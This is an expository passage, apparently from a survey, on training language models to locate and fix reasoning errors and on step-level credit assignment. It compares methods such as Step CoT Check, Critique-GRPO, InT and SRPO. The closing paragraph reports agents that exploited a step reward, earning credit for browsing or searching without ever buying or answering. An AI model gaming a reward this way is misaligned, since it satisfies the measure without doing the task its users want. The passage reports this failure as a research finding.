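In SCoRe, the reviser has to find the error itself. *Learning to Check* (2024) trains that skill directly, using a format called Step CoT Check. For each step of a solution, the model checks whether the step has a useful goal, whether its expression fits the problem, and whether the calculation is right, which it tests by reversing the calculation. In the pen problem, 34 + 4 gives 38 instead of 36, so step 2 fails. The model stops at the first wrong step, summarizes the error and writes a new solution.

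GPT-4 wrote the training examples for wrong solutions. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand and found that 43 were fully correct, 5 had the right error location but an inaccurate analysis, and 2 had the wrong location. They replaced about 4,000 of the 7,473 ordinary training solutions with checks and corrections, so the amount of data stayed the same.

They compared this format with two simpler ones, in which the model named the first wrong step immediately or judged each step without explaining. These are the results on GSM8K for two Llama 2 models:

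| Training | 7B, first answer | 7B, corrected | 13B, first answer | 13B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 32.6% | – | 45.6% | – |
| Names the first wrong step | 27.2% | 32.5% | 43.5% | 48.1% |
| Judges each step | 25.1% | 32.4% | 43.7% | 48.8% |
| Explains, then judges each step | 27.9% | 34.8% | 45.3% | 51.2% |

Writing out the reasons gave the best final result for both models, and the 13B model showed the same pattern on three other benchmarks. For the 7B model, much of the gain from correction only made up for worse first answers. There was also no plain retry for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from having another attempt.

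### Credit assignment in a ten-step solution

Feedback can also be used to improve a model's first answers. Training then requires identifying which parts of an attempt contributed to its success or failure, a problem known as credit assignment.

Suppose a model fails all four of its attempts at a problem. One attempt has ten steps of equal length, of which the first six are sound and the seventh is wrong. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. All four rewards are 0, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. If one of the other attempts had succeeded, the average would be 0.25 and every step of the failed solution would score −0.25. Training would then discourage the six sound steps as much as the mistake.

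Labelling the first wrong step separates the sound steps before it from the rest of the solution. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic only to find that step, then gives the steps before it a partial reward α. With α = 0.5, a ten-step solution whose first six steps are sound has an average reward of 0.3 per step. If all four attempts at a problem follow this pattern, subtracting the average gives steps 1 to 6 a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 and steps 7 to 10 a score of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

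A written critique has to produce a revision that the model can learn from, because the critique itself doesn't assign scores to steps. Suppose a critique leads to one correct revision that keeps steps 1 to 6 word for word. Adding the revision to the group makes the average reward 0.2, so the failed attempts score −0.2 and the revision scores +0.8. Steps 1 to 6 appear in both the revision and the attempt it corrects, so the net effect on them is about +0.6.

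| Training signal | Steps 1–6 | Original steps 7–10 | A better step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, all attempts fail | 0 | 0 | Not supplied |
| First wrong step labeled | +0.2 | −0.3 | Not supplied |
| Critique and one correct revision | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The signs matter more than the sizes, which depend on the settings. The model learns the most from the critique here, but only because the revision succeeded. If the reviser had started over with another method, steps 1 to 6 would have kept their −0.2 even though they were right.

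Steps 8 to 10 may reason correctly from a wrong result, as step 3 of the pen solution does. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids judging such steps on their own by labeling the whole solution up to each step. Once a solution contains an error, it still contains that error after more steps are added.

Liu and colleagues found at least one sound step before the first error in 88 percent of 3,000 wrong solutions. On average, these clean prefixes made up 34 percent of the solution. For 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded from at least one of its own clean prefixes. The restarts had many more chances than the original 32 attempts, since each problem had up to 32 prefixes, with 32 continuations from each. That may explain the apparent conflict with *InT*, where clean prefixes didn't help on very hard problems.

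### Verdicts and critiques in reinforcement learning

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a verdict with a reasoned critique inside the training loop. The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning, which still failed all four attempts on 29 percent of its training questions. When it revised its answers to these questions, it solved 7.1 percent of them with only a verdict and 55.4 percent with a step-by-step critique. Adding the correct final answer to the verdict made no difference, which is odd, since the model could have copied it.

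They then trained new models with each kind of feedback. When every first attempt at a question failed, the model revised its attempts, and they added some of the revisions to the training group. The table shows average scores on eight math, science and general benchmarks, where the trained models answered without feedback.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
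| Outcome reward only (best version) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| With revisions after a verdict | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| With revisions after a verdict and the answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| With revisions after a step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The critique's advantage of 48 points in immediate revision shrank to between 2 and 3 points after training. The remaining advantage is uncertain for Qwen2.5-7B, because about 70 percent of it comes from solving five more problems in two small competitions. The verdict alone produced nearly half of the total gain over outcome rewards.

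The gains also depended on how training used the revisions. Adding language feedback raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by only 0.6 points at first. Choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to correct but unfamiliar wording added 3.1. The critiques combined location, diagnosis and advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of giving the location.

Critique-GRPO trains the model to answer without feedback, and *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains it to use feedback. A rule-based program reports where and why an answer fails, such as which constraint it violates, and the model writes several revisions. One training objective makes good revisions more likely when the model sees only the original question. The other compares revisions written after the same feedback and rewards the better ones. As the model gets better at using feedback, it produces better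 revisions to learn from.

On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under constraints, FBOS-RL achieved a best pass rate that was a relative 7.9 percent higher than GRPO's for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 percent higher for Qwen3-14B. It matched GRPO's best result with 1.5 and 2.1 times fewer attempts, respectively. This is good evidence for detailed feedback that a program can check, but the comparison with GRPO doesn't separate the effect of telling the model where an error is from the effect of telling it why it is an error.

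### Replacing the wrong step or restarting there

*InT* compares local and general correction more closely. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct steps up to its first error, followed by a replacement for the wrong step. They left out the rest of the solution because including it cut the number of test problems solved from 202 to 111 out of 235. They suspect that training on complete solutions makes the model explore less during later reinforcement learning.

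In another version, the model rewrote the whole solution. In both versions, the model had a reference solution and then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. Averaged over four test sets, the model trained on single replacement steps scored 34.9, compared with 28.7 for complete rewrites and 32.0 for reinforcement learning alone. The advantage over reinforcement learning alone is larger in the paper's own averages, 33.7 against 28.3, but these include the training problems.

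Local corrections may work better because they change so little of the model's output. A replacement step usually had fewer than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averaged nearly 7,000, so most of the training text was what the model would have written anyway. Complete rewrites were less like its usual output, and imitating them may have disturbed skills it already had.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the location of an error without supplying a correction. Its method, SRPO, asks the model to find the first wrong step in a failed attempt, deletes that step and everything after it, and samples four continuations. Training changes only how the model continues, so the kept steps are neither rewarded nor penalized. A control called RRPO restarts from a random step.

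On coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than RRPO or GRPO. It had the best score on seven of ten reasoning benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. But on new problems from the olympiad collection used for training, it scored slightly lower than random restarts, with 25.5 percent against 25.7 for Qwen and 24.8 against 26.1 for OLMo. The gains on other subjects are hard to interpret because some results varied by more than ten points between training runs.

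### When the training critic is wrong

Suppose the error in the ten-step solution is at step 7, but a critic places it at step 4. A reward based on that label discourages steps 4 to 6, which are correct. If the critic places the error at step 9, the reward encourages steps 7 and 8, including the mistake.

False pointers do less damage when they are used only to choose where to restart. According to Claude Opus 4.5, about half of SRPO's restarts on coding problems came after the error, leaving it in the prefix. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 16.3 percent of these late restarts, compared with 28.7 percent when the prefix had no error. The late restarts wasted attempts, but rewards still depended on tests, and the training didn't reinforce the mistake in the kept steps.

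Checking the final answer also filters out some bad critiques. *Learning to Check* kept a correction for training only if it reached the right answer. A false diagnosis can still pass this test when the reviser solves the problem anyway, as in the gift-bag example. Critique-GRPO has less protection when its critic writes step-by-step critiques, because the critic's conclusion then also sets the reward. Only about 60 percent of those critiques were valid on questions the model had persistently failed, yet training with them still produced the best models. Imperfect critiques can evidently be useful if enough of them lead to good revisions.

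A critic can also become less accurate as the model it judges changes. In *GLoRe*, an outcome critic correctly judged 64 percent of solutions from the model that had supplied its training data, but 51 percent of solutions from an earlier version of that model. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so a critic that was reliable at the start may later need retraining.

A model trained with correct error labels can still learn the wrong behavior if it is rewarded for sound steps without having to produce a result. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports early experiments that rewarded agents for the steps before their first error. On a simulated shopping site, these agents scored 42 points lower than agents trained with an existing method, because they earned credit for browsing without buying anything. On a task that required searching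 for information and then answering a question, success fell to zero. Agents earned credit for searching but not for answering, and in 96 percent of the runs they never gave an answer.
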